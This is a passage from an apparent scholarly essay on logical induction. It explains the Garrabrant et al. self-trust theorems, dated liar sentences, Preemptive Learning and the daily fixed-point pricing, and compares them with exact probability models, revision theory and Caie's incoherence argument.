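These philosophers mostly have ordinary facts in mind. Spohn (2023) restricts Reflection to empirical propositions and considers the epistemology of the formal sciences a separate topic. For ordinary facts, the laws of probability account for much of the agreement between current beliefs and expected later ones. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a detective who may find evidence tomorrow that Miss Scarlet is the murderer. The detective's credence today in Scarlet's guilt is already an average of what it would be with and without the evidence, weighted by how likely she is to find it.

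A reasoner working on arithmetic can change its credences by computing for longer, without new outside evidence. The detective's calculation does not cover this case because it assumes a coherent reasoner, which would have been certain of every theorem from the start. Logical inductors are incoherent at every finite stage, so their trust in later credences needs a different basis.

The case for approximate self-trust rests on a market. The inductor's credence P_n(φ) is the price on day n of a share that pays a dollar if φ is true. The inductor also receives a growing list of theorems of Γ, which settle bets on the sentences they prove or refute. Traders are polynomial-time programs that place orders at each day's prices, and their orders must vary continuously with those prices. A sequence of daily price lists is a logical inductor if no trader can exploit it, which means making unlimited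 profits at limited risk.

We also need a way to pick out later days. A deferral function f assigns to each day n a day f(n) such that

- f(n) is later than n;
- a program can compute f(n) in time polynomial in f(n) itself.

The function f(n) = n + 1, which gives the next day, is allowed. So is f(n) = 2ⁿ, because the second condition compares the running time with f(n), which can be much larger than n.

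The last ingredient is an expected value. Let X be a quantity between 0 and 1 that the background theory Γ pins down to a single value, such as the output of a program. The inductor's expectation of X on day n is

E_n(X) = (1/n) × [P_n("X > 0") + P_n("X > 1/n") + … + P_n("X > (n−1)/n")].

On day 10, the inductor's expectation of X is the average of its credences that X exceeds 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. If the inductor is certain that X is 0.73, eight of the ten credences are 1 and the expectation is 0.8. The rounding error shrinks as the day number n grows. Since Γ can describe any computation, X can also be the inductor's own price on a later day.

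Garrabrant and colleagues' first two theorems on self-trust apply to any deferral function f and any efficiently computable sequences of quantities X_n and sentences φ_n. A sequence is efficiently computable if a program can write down its nth member in time polynomial in n. Here ≈ means the difference between the two sides tends to zero as n grows.

Theorem 4.12.1 (Expected Future Expectations): E_n(X_n) ≈ E_n("E_f(n)(X_n)").

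Theorem 4.12.2 (No Expected Net Update): P_n(φ_n) ≈ E_n("P_f(n)(φ_n)").

The second is the averaging consequence of van Fraassen's Reflection applied to mathematics, and it holds only approximately. Once the inductor has learned the pattern, it no longer assigns sentences a low probability while expecting to assign them a high one tomorrow.

### Buying now to sell later

The proof of Theorem 4.12.1 considers the difference between X_n and its later expectation, B_n = X_n − E_f(n)(X_n). We want to show that the inductor's expectation of B_n on day n tends to zero. The proof first shows this for the expectation on day f(n), then uses that result to show it for day n.

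A logical inductor learns its own current credences and expectations with an error that tends to zero, because Γ proves what each day's prices were and traders could profit from lasting mistakes about them. On day f(n), its expectation of X_n therefore nearly equals its expectation of the quantity "today's expectation of X_n", so its expectation of B_n is close to zero.

To apply the result about current expectations, Garrabrant and colleagues need one quantity for every day m. They use X_n if m is f(n), and 0 otherwise. A program must be able to compute the entry for day m in time polynomial in m. It can do this by running f on each number below m and stopping any run that exceeds the time limit for computing an answer of m. This is why the definition of a deferral function limits the running time of f.

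The sentences also need a short name for the later day, f(n). If f(n) is 2 to the power 2ⁿ, writing out its digits takes more than polynomial time in n, so the sentences that the inductor considers on day n contain a program for f and the input n instead. Γ proves that this program and input name the same day as the long numeral, and the inductor learns to treat the two names alike.

A theorem called Preemptive Learning then carries the result back. For sentences, it has two halves:

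lim inf P_n(φ_n) = lim inf (highest price of φ_n from day n on),

lim sup P_n(φ_n) = lim sup (lowest price of φ_n from day n on).

Here "lim inf" is the lowest level that the sequence keeps returning to, or close to, as n grows, and "lim sup" is the highest. (Strictly, the "highest price" is the least upper bound of the prices, and the "lowest price" is the greatest lower bound.) The first half means that if every φ_n will eventually reach a price of at least 0.7, then for large n its price on day n is already at least about 0.7. The second half means that if every φ_n will eventually fall to 0.7 or below, then for large n its price on day n is already at most about 0.7.

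The same theorem holds for expectations of quantities like B_n. The expectation of B_n is close to zero on day f(n), so from day n on, its highest value is at least about zero and its lowest is at most about zero. The two halves of Preemptive Learning then bound its value on day n from below and above by about zero, which proves Theorem 4.12.1. Theorem 4.12.2 follows in the same way, because the expectation of a quantity that is 1 if φ_n is true and 0 otherwise approaches the credence in φ_n.

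Preemptive Learning follows from the bookie's trick. Suppose its first half failed. Then for some price b and margin ε, infinitely many of the sentences would have prices below b − ε on their own days, even though the prices of all but finitely many later rise above b + ε. A trader could buy shares in each underpriced sentence on its own day and sell them once the price had risen, without knowing in advance when that would happen. Once it had sold all its shares, its profit would not depend on whether the sentence was true or whether Γ could ever settle it.

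One difficulty is that the trader could spend money faster than it earns it. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a trader that, on each day k, spends a dollar on something it can sell for two dollars, but not until day 4k. By day n it has spent n dollars and taken in about n/2, so its debt keeps growing even though every purchase eventually makes a profit.

They solve this by giving the trader a one-dollar budget. The trader scales down each new purchase so that its unfinished investments never total more than a dollar, and it can reuse the money once an investment has secured its profit. Its possible losses then stay below a dollar, while its profits grow without limit if substantial underpricing keeps recurring. By definition, no trader can do this to a logical inductor, so substantial underpricing must eventually stop.

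### From agreement to trust

A reasoner can satisfy Theorem 4.12.2 and still have no trust in its later self. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* describes a reasoner that gives φ credence 0.5 and is sure that it will soon find out whether φ is true. It is also sure that it will react insanely, giving φ credence 0 if φ is true and 1 if φ is false. Its expected later credence is therefore 0.5, as the theorem requires.

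To exclude such a case, one has to look separately at the occasions when the later credence is high. Theorem 4.12.3 (No Expected Net Update under Conditionals) does this by adding a weight w between 0 and 1:

E_n("X_n × w_f(n)") ≈ E_n("E_f(n)(X_n) × w_f(n)").

The weight may depend on the prices up to day f(n), as long as it varies continuously with them and an efficient program can write down its formula. Let X_n be 1 if φ_n is true and 0 if not, and let the weight be 1 when the later credence is well above 0.7 and 0 when it is below. For the insane reasoner, the left side is 0, because φ is false whenever the later credence is high. The right side is 0.5, because there is an even chance that the later credence will be 1. The two sides differ, so a logical inductor cannot go on believing that φ is false whenever its later credence is high.

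The proof needs only one new step. By day f(n), the prices have determined the weight, so it is an ordinary number that can multiply both sides of the result about current expectations. As before, Preemptive Learning then extends the equation back to day n.

The weight that matters most for trust is the continuous threshold indicator. For a threshold p and a width δ, written Ind_δ(x > p), it is

- 0 if x is at most p;
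- (x − p)/δ if x lies between p and p + δ;
- 1 if x is above p + δ.

With p = 0.95 and δ = 0.01, a later credence of 0.94 counts for nothing, 0.955 counts for a half, and 0.97 counts in full. Theorem 4.12.4 (Self-Trust) uses this indicator, with widths δ_n and thresholds p_n that may change from day to day. Write I_n for Ind_δₙ(P_f(n)(φ_n) > p_n), and 1(φ_n) for the quantity that is 1 if φ_n is true and 0 otherwise. Then

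E_n("1(φ_n) × I_n") ≳ p_n × E_n("I_n"),

where ≳ means that any shortfall on the left tends to zero. This follows from the previous theorem with I_n as the weight, which lets us replace 1(φ_n) by the later credence P_f(n)(φ_n). Since I_n is zero unless that later credence is above p_n, replacing the later credence by p_n can only make the product smaller.

Informally, dividing by the expected value of I_n shows that today's credence in φ_n, given that the later credence will be above p, is at least about p. For example, if an inductor assigns a conjecture a probability of 20% today, its probability today given that it will later assign more than 95% is still at least about 95%.

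The division is safe only if the expected value of I_n stays away from zero. If the probability that the inductor assigns to a high later credence tends to zero along the sequence, both sides of the theorem's inequality also tend to zero, and the inequality puts no limit on their ratio. So the theorem does not guarantee trust in a high later credence to which the inductor now assigns almost no probability.

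This approximate self-trust is still more than a system that relies on proof alone can have, because such a system cannot prove its own soundness. *A Formal Approach* explains that the inductor gets a comparable principle by replacing proof with high confidence and truth with probable truth.

### A liar about a later day

The gradual threshold might look like a technical convenience, but a liar sentence shows that the theorem would be false without it. Let φ_n be a sentence for which Γ proves

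φ_n if and only if P_f(n)(φ_n) < 0.5.

On day f(n), φ_n is a probabilistic liar sentence about the inductor's current credence. A price well below 0.5 would make φ_n true and a price well above 0.5 would make it false, so traders could profit if such prices kept recurring. For large n, its price that day is therefore extremely close to 0.5, and φ_n is true or false depending on which side of 0.5 the price falls. By Preemptive Learning, its price on day n is also close to 0.5.

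Suppose we ask the inductor on day n for its credence in φ_n given that the later credence will be *exactly* 0.5. Since 0.5 is not below 0.5, φ_n is false in that case, and the answer is close to 0. If we ask instead for its credence given that the later credence will be *extremely close* to 0.5, the answer is about 0.5. The inductor already expected the later credence to be close to 0.5, and the condition gives no information about which side of 0.5 it will fall on.

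A sharp version of self-trust would require

P_n("φ_n and P_f(n)(φ_n) ≥ 0.5") ≳ 0.5 × P_n("P_f(n)(φ_n) ≥ 0.5").

The left side tends to 0, because Γ refutes the sentence in quotation marks for every n. On the right, "P_f(n)(φ_n) ≥ 0.5" is equivalent to not-φ_n, which has a credence of about 0.5, so the right side is about 0.25. The sharp version therefore fails by about 0.25, and this gap does not vanish as n grows.

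A gradual threshold avoids the conflict. Take p = 0.49 and δ = 0.005. For large n, the later price is above 0.495, so the indicator is 1 whether the price is just below or just above 0.5. The theorem then requires the inductor's credence in φ_n to be at least about 0.49, and it is about 0.5.

Setting the threshold at 0.5 itself is a harder test. The indicator is then positive only when the later price is above 0.5, where φ_n is false, so the left side of the theorem tends to zero. For the inequality to hold, the expected value of the indicator must also tend to zero, so the inductor must expect any excess of the liar's later price over 0.5 to be tiny compared with the width δ_n. This holds for any positive fractional widths that a program can compute efficiently, including ones that halve every day.

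Garrabrant and colleagues call the weaker theorem more desirable than the sharp version, which seems right. Under the sharp version, a reasoner would have to defer to a later credence of 0.5 in a sentence even when it can see that this credence would make the sentence false. *A Formal Approach* explains that anyone who knows the exact later price of the liar can work out whether it is true, and so can do better than the later reasoner that set the price. Knowing the price only approximately gives no such advantage.

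The proof cannot use the sharp condition because weights must vary continuously with prices. The existence of logical inductors depends on the same requirement. If a trader could switch abruptly from buying the liar sentence to selling it as its price crossed 0.5, there might be no price at which the trader stopped trading.

The example also counts against van Fraassen's Reflection as he stated it. With r = 0.5, Reflection requires a credence of 0.5 in φ_n on the supposition that the later credence is exactly 0.5. The example involves no drugs or memory loss, and the later reasoner may be working as well as any computable reasoner can. Briggs's qualified principle avoids the problem only because it assumes perfect introspection, which no coherent reasoner can have about its own liar sentence. Bronfman's objection to assuming perfect access is a strong one for sentences like this.

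### Which later beliefs the theorems cover

Garrabrant and colleagues summarize these results, "speaking roughly", by writing that logical inductors trust their future beliefs to be accurate and to change only for good reasons. This describes the inductor's attitude, and the theorems do not imply that the later beliefs are true. Suppose a reasoner gives every sentence in some sequence a credence of 0.5 forever, ignores all proofs, and knows that it will do so. Its expected later credence equals its present one. Its present credence given that its later credence will be above 0.4 is 0.5, which is at least 0.4, so it passes both tests without learning anything.

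The trading argument has the same limitation. If the price of a false sentence were predictably going to rise to 99 cents, a trader could profit by buying it today, so today's price would have to rise too. The reasoner would then be like someone who becomes sure they can fly before taking the drug. Other theorems rule out such mistakes in the long run for whole sequences of false sentences that Γ can refute, because a trader could sell the overpriced shares and wait for the refutations. The case for relying on a logical inductor's later beliefs therefore depends on the whole criterion, of which self-trust is only one consequence.

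In the theorems, P_f(n) stands for the prices that the same algorithm produces on day f(n), so they give no reason to trust the resulting prices if someone tampers with the machine or replaces the program with a successor of a different design. For the same reason, they don't cover beliefs changed by drugs or drink. The inductor cannot forget a proof, because the list of theorems it receives only grows.

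Trust in later credences does not automatically extend to their limit, either. The final credence P_∞(φ) is the limit of the daily prices of φ rather than the price on any one day, and it need not be computable. Garrabrant (2016), in *Logical Inductors that trust their limits*, asks whether some logical inductor for Peano arithmetic expects its final credences to match its present ones. For this question to make sense inside Peano arithmetic, the theory must at least prove that the final credences exist. One can arrange this by adding an instruction to the inductor to set every price to 0 forever if the axioms turn out to be inconsistent. Because the axioms are consistent, the instruction never takes effect.

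But Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, and the inductor never becomes certain of that consistency. The inductor's credence in a trivial truth such as "0 = 0" approaches 1, and so does its expectation of its credence on day f(n), for any deferral function f. Its expectation of its *final* credence approaches only its final credence that arithmetic is consistent, which is below 1. So it can trust its credences on every later day that it can compute and still remain uncertain about its final credences. Garrabrant left open whether a different construction could avoid this. A reader suggested one, then marked a step in the argument as false.

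In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) ask what kind of trust an agent needs if it can change itself. They define trust so that one agent trusts another, which may be its own later self, if it would not prefer to modify that agent when given the chance. Trust in this sense depends on what the agent wants and which modifications are available, as well as on its credences. They start from logical induction because it handles self-referential reasoning, but conclude that it does not supply everything their account of decisions needs.

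One gap is that a logical inductor cannot suppose as much about its later self as Reflection requires. In Maher's statement of Reflection, you suppose an entire set of later credences and work out what you should believe now if those will be yours. A logical inductor has opinions about only finitely many sentences on any day. Demski and colleagues point out that a sentence listing all its credences on a later day would be far longer than any sentence it has an opinion about today. The self-trust theorem avoids this problem because the inductor supposes only one later credence at a time.

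They report an unpublished proposal by Sam Eisenstat, Bayesian Logical Induction, that would fill the gap. It starts from a logical inductor whose prices already obey the laws of probability for simple logical combinations of sentences, and adds rules for the very long sentences that the original leaves out. Each day's change in credences then counts as ordinary conditioning on an observation, as the detective's did. Demski and colleagues describe their ideas for building a decision theory on this as preliminary, and they have not yet proved a trust result for reasoners that are uncertain about their own computations.

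## The view that the two approaches answer different questions

On a third view, the exact models and logical induction deal with different sentences, although they look like rivals because each has to handle a sentence that holds if and only if its own probability is below some number. In logical induction, the probability is the one a particular program assigns on a particular day, and arithmetic determines whether the sentence is true, whereas in the exact models, "the probability of this sentence" has no referent until a model supplies one. The parts of this view come from different authors.

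### A program and a date

Garrabrant and colleagues use a sequence of liar sentences χ_1, χ_2 and so on, one for each day. For a fixed threshold p between 0 and 1, Γ proves

χ_n if and only if P_n(χ_n) < p.

Here P_n abbreviates an arithmetical formula that describes what the program does on day n, so nobody has to decide how to interpret P. One can find out whether χ_100 is true by running the program through day 100 and comparing the price of χ_100 with p. The run is finite, so Γ proves the result.

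Each dated liar χ_n is therefore eventually settled as true or false. With p = 0.8, the price of χ_n on day n is very close to 0.8 for large n, but anyone with enough computing power can work out afterwards which side of 0.8 it was on. The inductor's later prices for χ_n then approach 1 or 0. Garrabrant and colleagues also show that the proportion of true sentences among the first n liars keeps returning to about 0.8 as n grows. The 2013 model has a single liar sentence with that threshold, whose credence is always 0.8.

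Dates also change what self-knowledge consists of. For one particular φ and n, nothing guarantees that the inductor knows on day n whether P_n(φ) is above 0.7, because it may not yet have learned how that claim relates to its own prices. The guarantee covers sequences. Take any efficiently computable sequence of sentences φ_n, bounds a_n and b_n that an efficient program can specify in terms of the prices so far, and efficiently computable positive margins δ_n that shrink to zero. Theorem 4.11.1 (Introspection) supplies errors ε_n, also shrinking to zero, such that on every day n

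- if P_n(φ_n) lies between a_n + δ_n and b_n − δ_n, then P_n("a_n < P_n(φ_n) < b_n") > 1 − ε_n;
- if P_n(φ_n) is not between a_n − δ_n and b_n + δ_n, then P_n("a_n < P_n(φ_n) < b_n") < ε_n.

Without the margins and errors, the first line would amount to the reflection principle of Christiano and his co-authors for a dated probability.

Dates in logical induction work differently from Tarski's levels. A sentence that the inductor prices on day n can refer to the prices of that same day, a later day, or every day at once, because all of these are facts about one program. General claims about the program's reliability are therefore ordinary statements of arithmetic, whereas they can be expressed in a typed language only one level at a time.

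Adding dates does not remove the paradox, however. Cieśliński and colleagues add dates to their theory RKf, along with van Fraassen's Reflection, and prove that a reasoner whose credences stay the same over some interval cannot be certain that they will. The proof uses a liar sentence λ that is true if and only if the reasoner's later credence in it is below 1. On the supposition that the later credence will be 1, λ is false, yet Reflection requires credence 1 in λ on that supposition. The reasoner can avoid the clash only by giving the supposition credence 0, which means giving λ credence 1 now. The theory proves this, so the reasoner is certain that its present credence in λ is 1. If it were also certain that its credences will not change, it would be certain that the later credence is 1 and therefore that λ is false, which contradicts its present credence of 1 in λ.

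Making the liar sentence refer to a particular day gives it a truth value, but coherence still conflicts with some attractive principles about one's own credences. Logical inductors avoid the contradiction because they satisfy neither coherence nor Reflection exactly on any day.

### Probability without a date

RKf has an undated probability symbol, which Cieśliński and colleagues intend to express subjective rational probability, the degree to which a rational person believes a sentence. They contrast this with a semantic concept of probability, which they find in an earlier paper by Leitgeb and in one by Campbell-Moore, Horsten and Leitgeb. Semantic probability measures a property of the sentence itself, such as how often it holds along a revision sequence.

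Neither description determines a probability for the liar sentence. Cieśliński and colleagues show that RKf is true under some interpretation with only the ordinary whole numbers by constructing one. They run a revision sequence for truth through all the finite stages, starting from the hypothesis that no sentence is true. They then collect the sentences that eventually stay true and extend these to a consistent set that contains, for each sentence, either it or its negation. Sentences in the final set get probability 1 and the rest get 0.

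The liar sentence that holds if and only if its probability is not 1 never settles, so the final set can contain either the liar or its negation. Its probability is therefore 1 in some interpretations and 0 in others, and nothing in RKf favors either answer. This supports the claim that an undated predicate needs a semantics before questions about it have answers. By contrast, one can find P_100(χ_100) by running a program.

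Some undated theories have no such interpretation. Cieśliński and colleagues also study a stronger theory with the Gaifman condition as an axiom. It is consistent, but it cannot be true of the ordinary whole numbers alone, which they consider almost as bad as inconsistency.

The distinction between subjective and semantic probability does not separate the two approaches cleanly. Logical induction concerns belief, but so does RKf, which has no dates. Christiano and his co-authors also wanted credences for a machine. Undated principles about belief can also be inconsistent. Van Fraassen considered it uncontroversial that your credence in A should be r on the supposition that your current credence in A is r. This is the same-time version of his Reflection principle, and Cieśliński and colleagues show that adding it to RKf as an axiom makes RKf inconsistent.

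A better way to distinguish the questions is by whether anyone has specified whose probability is meant. An engineer who has written a program can look up the probability it assigns, but a theory of rational belief is supposed to hold for every rational reasoner, so it cannot rely on the answer from one program.

### The fixed point that sets each day's prices

It would be wrong to conclude that exact semantics uses fixed points and logical induction does without them. The inductor finds one every day.

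On day n, the algorithm combines the first n traders on a list of all efficient traders into a single trader, and limits each one's budget. The combined trader supplies a strategy that gives, for each sentence on a finite list, the number of shares it would buy at any possible prices, with negative numbers meaning sales. The algorithm then has to choose prices that respond to these orders, even though the orders depend on the prices.

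The Fixed Point Lemma (5.1.1) of Garrabrant and colleagues shows that there are always prices at which the strategy cannot profit, whichever of the sentences turn out to be true. The proof uses a price-adjustment map:

new price of φ = old price of φ + number of shares of φ ordered at the old prices.

Any result above 1 becomes 1, and any result below 0 becomes 0. Adding a number of shares to a price is odd, as they admit, but it works.

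A list of prices for k sentences is a point in a k-dimensional cube, and the map sends the cube into itself. The map is continuous because traders' orders must vary continuously with prices. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem says that every continuous map from such a cube to itself leaves some point fixed. No price moves at that point, so if the trader is still buying a sentence, its price must already be 1, and the trader is paying a dollar for a share that pays at most a dollar. If the trader is still selling, the price must already be 0 and the sale earns nothing, so the trader cannot make money at these prices either way.

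Suppose there is one sentence, and at price x the trader orders 2 × (0.6 − x) shares, so it buys below 60 cents and sells above. Unless the cap of 1 applies, the map sends x to 1.2 − x, and the fixed point is 0.6, where the trader orders nothing. If we start at 0.3 and keep applying the map, the price alternates between 0.9 and 0.3 forever. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists, but repeated adjustment may never reach it.

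The exact fixed point may involve irrational prices, which a program cannot write out in full, so the algorithm searches for a list of fractional prices that limits the trader's gain to at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars. Such a list exists close to the fixed point because the trader's largest possible gain varies continuously with the prices. The algorithm goes through all finite lists of fractional prices one at a time, calculates the trader's gain under every way of labelling the finitely many sentences true or false, and stops at the first list that keeps every gain within the limit.

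The limit on the combined trader's gain halves each day, from 50 cents on day 1 to about a tenth of a cent on day 10, so its total gain can never exceed a dollar. If any single efficient trader could make unlimited profits at limited risk, the combined trader could too. So no efficient trader can do this, and the prices form a logical inductor.

The fixed point that logical induction uses each day covers finitely many sentences and needs to be only approximately right, so a program can find it. No program can compute the 2013 fixed point, because it has to be exact for a whole language.

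The two fixed points also satisfy different conditions, and this difference matters more for the third view. In the 2013 proof, an assignment must give probability 1 to the true open-interval statements about itself, so the condition depends directly on what sentences mean. The daily search does not use their meaning. It checks every true/false labelling of the sentences, including impossible ones, and handles χ_n like any other sentence. An inductor therefore has to learn the self-knowledge that the exact model has by definition. Its prices come to agree with the sentences that describe them only because traders bet on those sentences and collect when Γ settles them.

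The mathematics is still closely related. Brouwer's theorem is the special case of Kakutani's in which each point maps to a single point instead of a set. The exact model needs Kakutani's theorem because it allows a range of credences at the liar's threshold. Logical induction can use Brouwer's because traders' orders are continuous. Garrabrant and colleagues mention a variation in which traders specify a set of acceptable trades at each price, which would again require something like Kakutani's theorem. Reflective oracles also rely on Kakutani's theorem, so someone could conceivably have discovered logical induction by starting from them.

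Exact answers are sometimes computable. *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* describes an explicitly computable variant of reflective oracles that answers accurately about programs that run for a short enough time and can consult the same oracle. Much of the difference in computability therefore comes from how many questions the fixed point must cover at once.

### Days and revision stages

Revision sequences resemble logical induction more closely than the 2013 model does, since both produce one assignment after another. Two papers also offer some precedent for reading the stages as steps in thinking. Leitgeb's *On the Probabilistic Convention T* (2008) proposes a theory of rational degrees of belief that can be derived from a quantitative version of the revision theory of truth. Campbell-Moore's *Limits in the Revision Theory* (2019) suggests using revision to model an agent who reflects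 rationally on her own credences.

The liar with threshold 0.8 behaves similarly in both approaches. Under Leitgeb's later rule, which counts stages, it is true at about 80% of them in the long run. In logical induction, the proportion of true sentences among the dated liars keeps returning to 80%. The limits also correspond. Campbell-Moore's strictest rule allows a limit stage to be any assignment that the earlier stages keep coming arbitrarily close to. A revision sequence may have many such assignments, but a logical inductor's prices converge, so P_∞ is the only one, and her rule would select it.

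But a day in logical induction is a different kind of thing from a stage in a revision sequence. The single sentence λ changes truth value between stages because the symbol P is reinterpreted at every stage, whereas each χ_n has a fixed truth value and only the probability the inductor assigns to it changes from day to day.

A revision step also applies a fixed rule to what came before, without new information, much like the price adjustments that alternated between 0.3 and 0.9. The inductor, by contrast, receives new theorems every day and searches for prices at which the alternation stops.

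Finally, revision continues past the limit, whereas logical induction has no day after P_∞ and no rule for calculating one. Campbell-Moore gives a reason for continuing from the theory of truth. "0 = 0" remains true however many times one puts "it is true that" in front of it, but revision may need stages beyond all the finite ones before that claim itself counts as true.

Campbell-Moore follows Nuel Belnap and Gupta in treating revision as a general account of circular definitions, in which a concept appears in its own definition. The price of χ_n is not circular in this sense, because although χ_n refers to its own price, an ordinary algorithm defines that price without using the truth value of χ_n. The revision stages help to analyse a concept that lacks a settled meaning, while the prices on successive days are the output of a program that is already well defined.

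### What a system would believe after unlimited thought

This suggests an argument that an AI system may need only dated sentences. The system is a program that its designers can name, and it has each of its credences at some time. Exact semantics can then be left to philosophers who study rationality in general.

The argument is good but incomplete, because some sentences about a program have no date. For example, one can ask what the system would believe if it could think forever. Garrabrant and colleagues cannot dismiss this question, because they require the beliefs a reasoner would have with infinite time to think to be logically consistent. For a logical inductor, these beliefs are the values P_∞. A program defines them, so a sentence about them has an ordinary truth value, even if no finite run of the program reveals it. A sentence that names a fully defined reasoner therefore needs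 no special semantics, whether or not it contains a date.

Having a truth value does not settle what the reasoner should believe. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* tests this with an assignment of credences, here called D, that meets the reflection principle exactly for its own defining formula. The formula describes two steps:

1. Search the base theory for a proof that D does *not* produce some particular finite list of outputs. If there is one, produce exactly those outputs.
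2. Otherwise, output a fixed point of the kind used in the 2013 proof, with D's own formula in place of the symbol P.

The first step never finds anything if the base theory is consistent. If there were such a proof, the theory could also prove that D finds it and then does what the proof rules out. The theory therefore cannot exclude any finite pattern of outputs for D. The fixed-point argument depends on this because, for any candidate assignment, the theory must be consistent with D having those values.

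In one version, a program could calculate D using a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given program eventually stops. This makes D limit-computable, meaning that an ordinary program could approach each of D's values by revising its guesses forever, with no way to determine how close they are. D is therefore a fair example of the beliefs some program would reach given unlimited time.

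One liar sentence is true if and only if D assigns it a probability below 0.8. Coherence and the reflection principle force D to assign it exactly 0.8, so the sentence is false. Because D is defined in arithmetic, the liar is a sentence of arithmetic, and D's error about it will not be corrected on any later day. The 2013 model could assign the right probability to every purely arithmetical sentence because its symbol P, and therefore its liar sentences, were not part of arithmetic.

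The base theory can rule out so little about D that someone reasoning within it can prove hardly anything specific about how D behaves. The post concedes that this weakens D's main potential use in designing agents that reason about themselves. A commenter replied that this may not matter as long as D is not dogmatically wrong about itself, because D can still learn from explicit observations of its own credences.

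The argument from dated sentences is therefore right that a designer does not need exact semantics to give sentences about a program their truth values. It does not show that the designer can ignore exact fixed points, since D's final beliefs agree with themselves only because its definition includes a fixed point. The trust theorems for logical inductors compare beliefs on one day with beliefs on another, so a designer cannot use them to find out what final beliefs a system could consistently hold about those same final beliefs.

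## Sentences whose truth depends on the exact credence given to them

The first dispute over whether logical induction is enough concerns the liar sentence. Each dated liar χ_n is true or false, and anyone who knows the exact probability the inductor gives it on day n knows which. The inductor still gives it an intermediate probability, and no trader in its market can make unlimited profit from that. One can call this a solution to the paradox, or object that the definition of a trader excludes the bettors who would expose the inductor's mistake.

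### How the price approaches the threshold

The result is Theorem 4.11.2 (Paradox Resistance) of Garrabrant and colleagues. If the dated liars χ_n have a fractional threshold p strictly between 0 and 1, then

P_n(χ_n) → p as n → ∞.

When p = 0.8, a price of 0.7 on day n makes χ_n true, so a share bought for 70 cents will pay a dollar. A price of 0.9 makes χ_n false, so a trader can sell a share for 90 cents and never pay anything out. If prices like these kept recurring, a trader could make unlimited profits, so such prices must eventually stop.

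The proof uses a continuous threshold indicator of width 1/n, which rises from 0 to 1 as the price falls below p. Whatever truth values are consistent with Γ,

Ind_1/n(P_n(χ_n) < p) × (1 − truth value of χ_n) = 0,

because the indicator is positive only when the price is below p, and χ_n is then true. A logical inductor learns provable patterns of this kind, so the equation becomes approximately true with the price in place of the truth value. But 1 − P_n(χ_n) is greater than 1 − p whenever the price is below p, so the indicator must tend to zero. The price therefore can't keep returning to any fixed distance below p. A matching argument deals with prices above p.

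The argument does not depend on the width being 1/n. With a width of 2⁻ⁿ, the same steps show that the price is eventually within 2⁻ⁿ of p.

Garrabrant and colleagues write that when p = 0.8, any efficient inspection must find the price 80% likely to be just below the threshold and 20% likely to be just above it. To see what produces these odds, suppose one trader orders 1000 × (0.8 − x) shares at price x. A second trader who always buys or always sells a tenth of a share then pushes the price to the side of 0.8 where their own bet fails. If they buy, the orders cancel at 0.8001, so χ_n is false and they lose about 8 cents. If they sell, the orders cancel at 0.7999, so χ_n is true and they lose about 2 cents.

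If constant buyers prevailed on most days, most of the liars would be false and constant sellers would profit. A constant seller gains 80 cents per share when a liar is false and loses 20 cents when it is true, so buyers and sellers both break even only if 80% of the liars are true.

The theorems guarantee only that the running frequency of true sentences among the liars keeps returning to 80%. Garrabrant and colleagues explain why the guarantee is this weak using an example where sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Each block has its own very distant digit of π, and all its sentences are true if that digit is even and false if it is odd. A reasoner who cannot compute these digits should give each sentence 50%. But after a true block of a billion sentences, at least 90% of the sentences so far are true, and a longer false block can later reverse this. The running frequency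 may therefore cross 50% repeatedly without settling there.

The liars could go through similar swings, because computing which side of 0.8 an earlier price fell on can take a long time. The swings die out if we count only days spaced far enough apart for a program to compute each liar's truth value before the next one arrives. On those days, the frequency of true liars converges to 80% by Theorem 4.3.8 (Unbiasedness From Feedback).

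### A bettor who uses the exact price

Suppose that 80% of the liars are true, and consider a bettor who looks at the day's price, buys one share if it is below 0.8, and otherwise sells one. When χ_n is true, the bettor has bought for about 80 cents a share that pays a dollar. When χ_n is false, the bettor has sold for about 80 cents a share that pays nothing. The average gain is

0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32 dollars a day.

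For other thresholds p, the average daily gain is 2p(1 − p) dollars, which is largest at p = 0.5, where the bettor makes 50 cents a day. The assumption about frequency affects only this average. This bettor wins every bet and gains at least about 20 cents each time, even if the frequency of truth never settles.

No permitted trader can do this, because the bettor's order jumps from buying a share to selling one at 0.8. A permitted trader can only approximate the jump with a ramp. It might buy a full share at prices below 0.799, sell a full share above 0.801, and change its order steadily in between. At a price of 0.8000001, it sells a ten-thousandth of a share and gains less than a hundredth of a cent. A steeper ramp would gain more at that price, but the inductor responds to steeper ramps by setting prices even closer to 0.8.

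Garrabrant and colleagues write that there is "no efficiently expressible method for identifying a bias in the price". This is true of methods whose orders vary continuously with the price, but the discontinuous rule "buy below 0.8, otherwise sell" identifies the error every time and is about as short and fast as a method can be. The inductor is therefore protected by the requirement that orders vary continuously with the price, not by a limit on the computing power used to produce them.

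They argue in defence that such a bettor would leave the market with no equilibrium price. The market would lose at least 20 cents at any price it set, so more computation cannot help. Garrabrant and colleagues conclude that a market with accurate beliefs about itself needs something like continuity. They suspect that limited reasoners in general can use it to avoid the classic paradoxes.

In this respect the defence succeeds: the inductor is not making an error that a better pricing algorithm would avoid.

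It does not explain why the inductor's price counts as a good answer. An explanation would have to give a reason to think that the permitted traders are the ones that matter.

Garrabrant and colleagues sketch some variations that suggest a reason. In one, traders never see the prices and can only sample truth values, with a sentence priced at 0.8 coming up "true" in 80% of samples. A trader that takes 100 samples of that sentence will typically misjudge its price by four percentage points, and telling 0.8 from 0.79999 would take more than a billion samples. The chance that such a trader buys varies smoothly with the price, so continuity needs no separate rule.

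In the variation where traders specify a set of acceptable trades at each price, the bettor's order could jump at 0.8, provided that at exactly 0.8 the bettor accepted anything between buying a share and selling one, including no trade. A price of 0.8 would satisfy this bettor. But no market can accommodate a bettor who insists on a full-sized trade at every price.

Continuity is therefore a natural assumption about anyone who observes the price with limited precision. It is less natural for a computer program, which stores the price as a fraction that anyone with access to its memory can read exactly.

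### Caie's case for incoherent credences

Michael Caie's "Rational Probabilistic Incoherence" (2013) draws a more radical conclusion from the same kind of sentence. As Campbell-Moore reports the argument, it concerns accuracy. A credence is accurate if it is close to 1 for a true sentence or close to 0 for a false one. The Brier penalty squares the distance for each sentence and adds up the results. (Campbell-Moore takes the average instead, which halves the figures below.)

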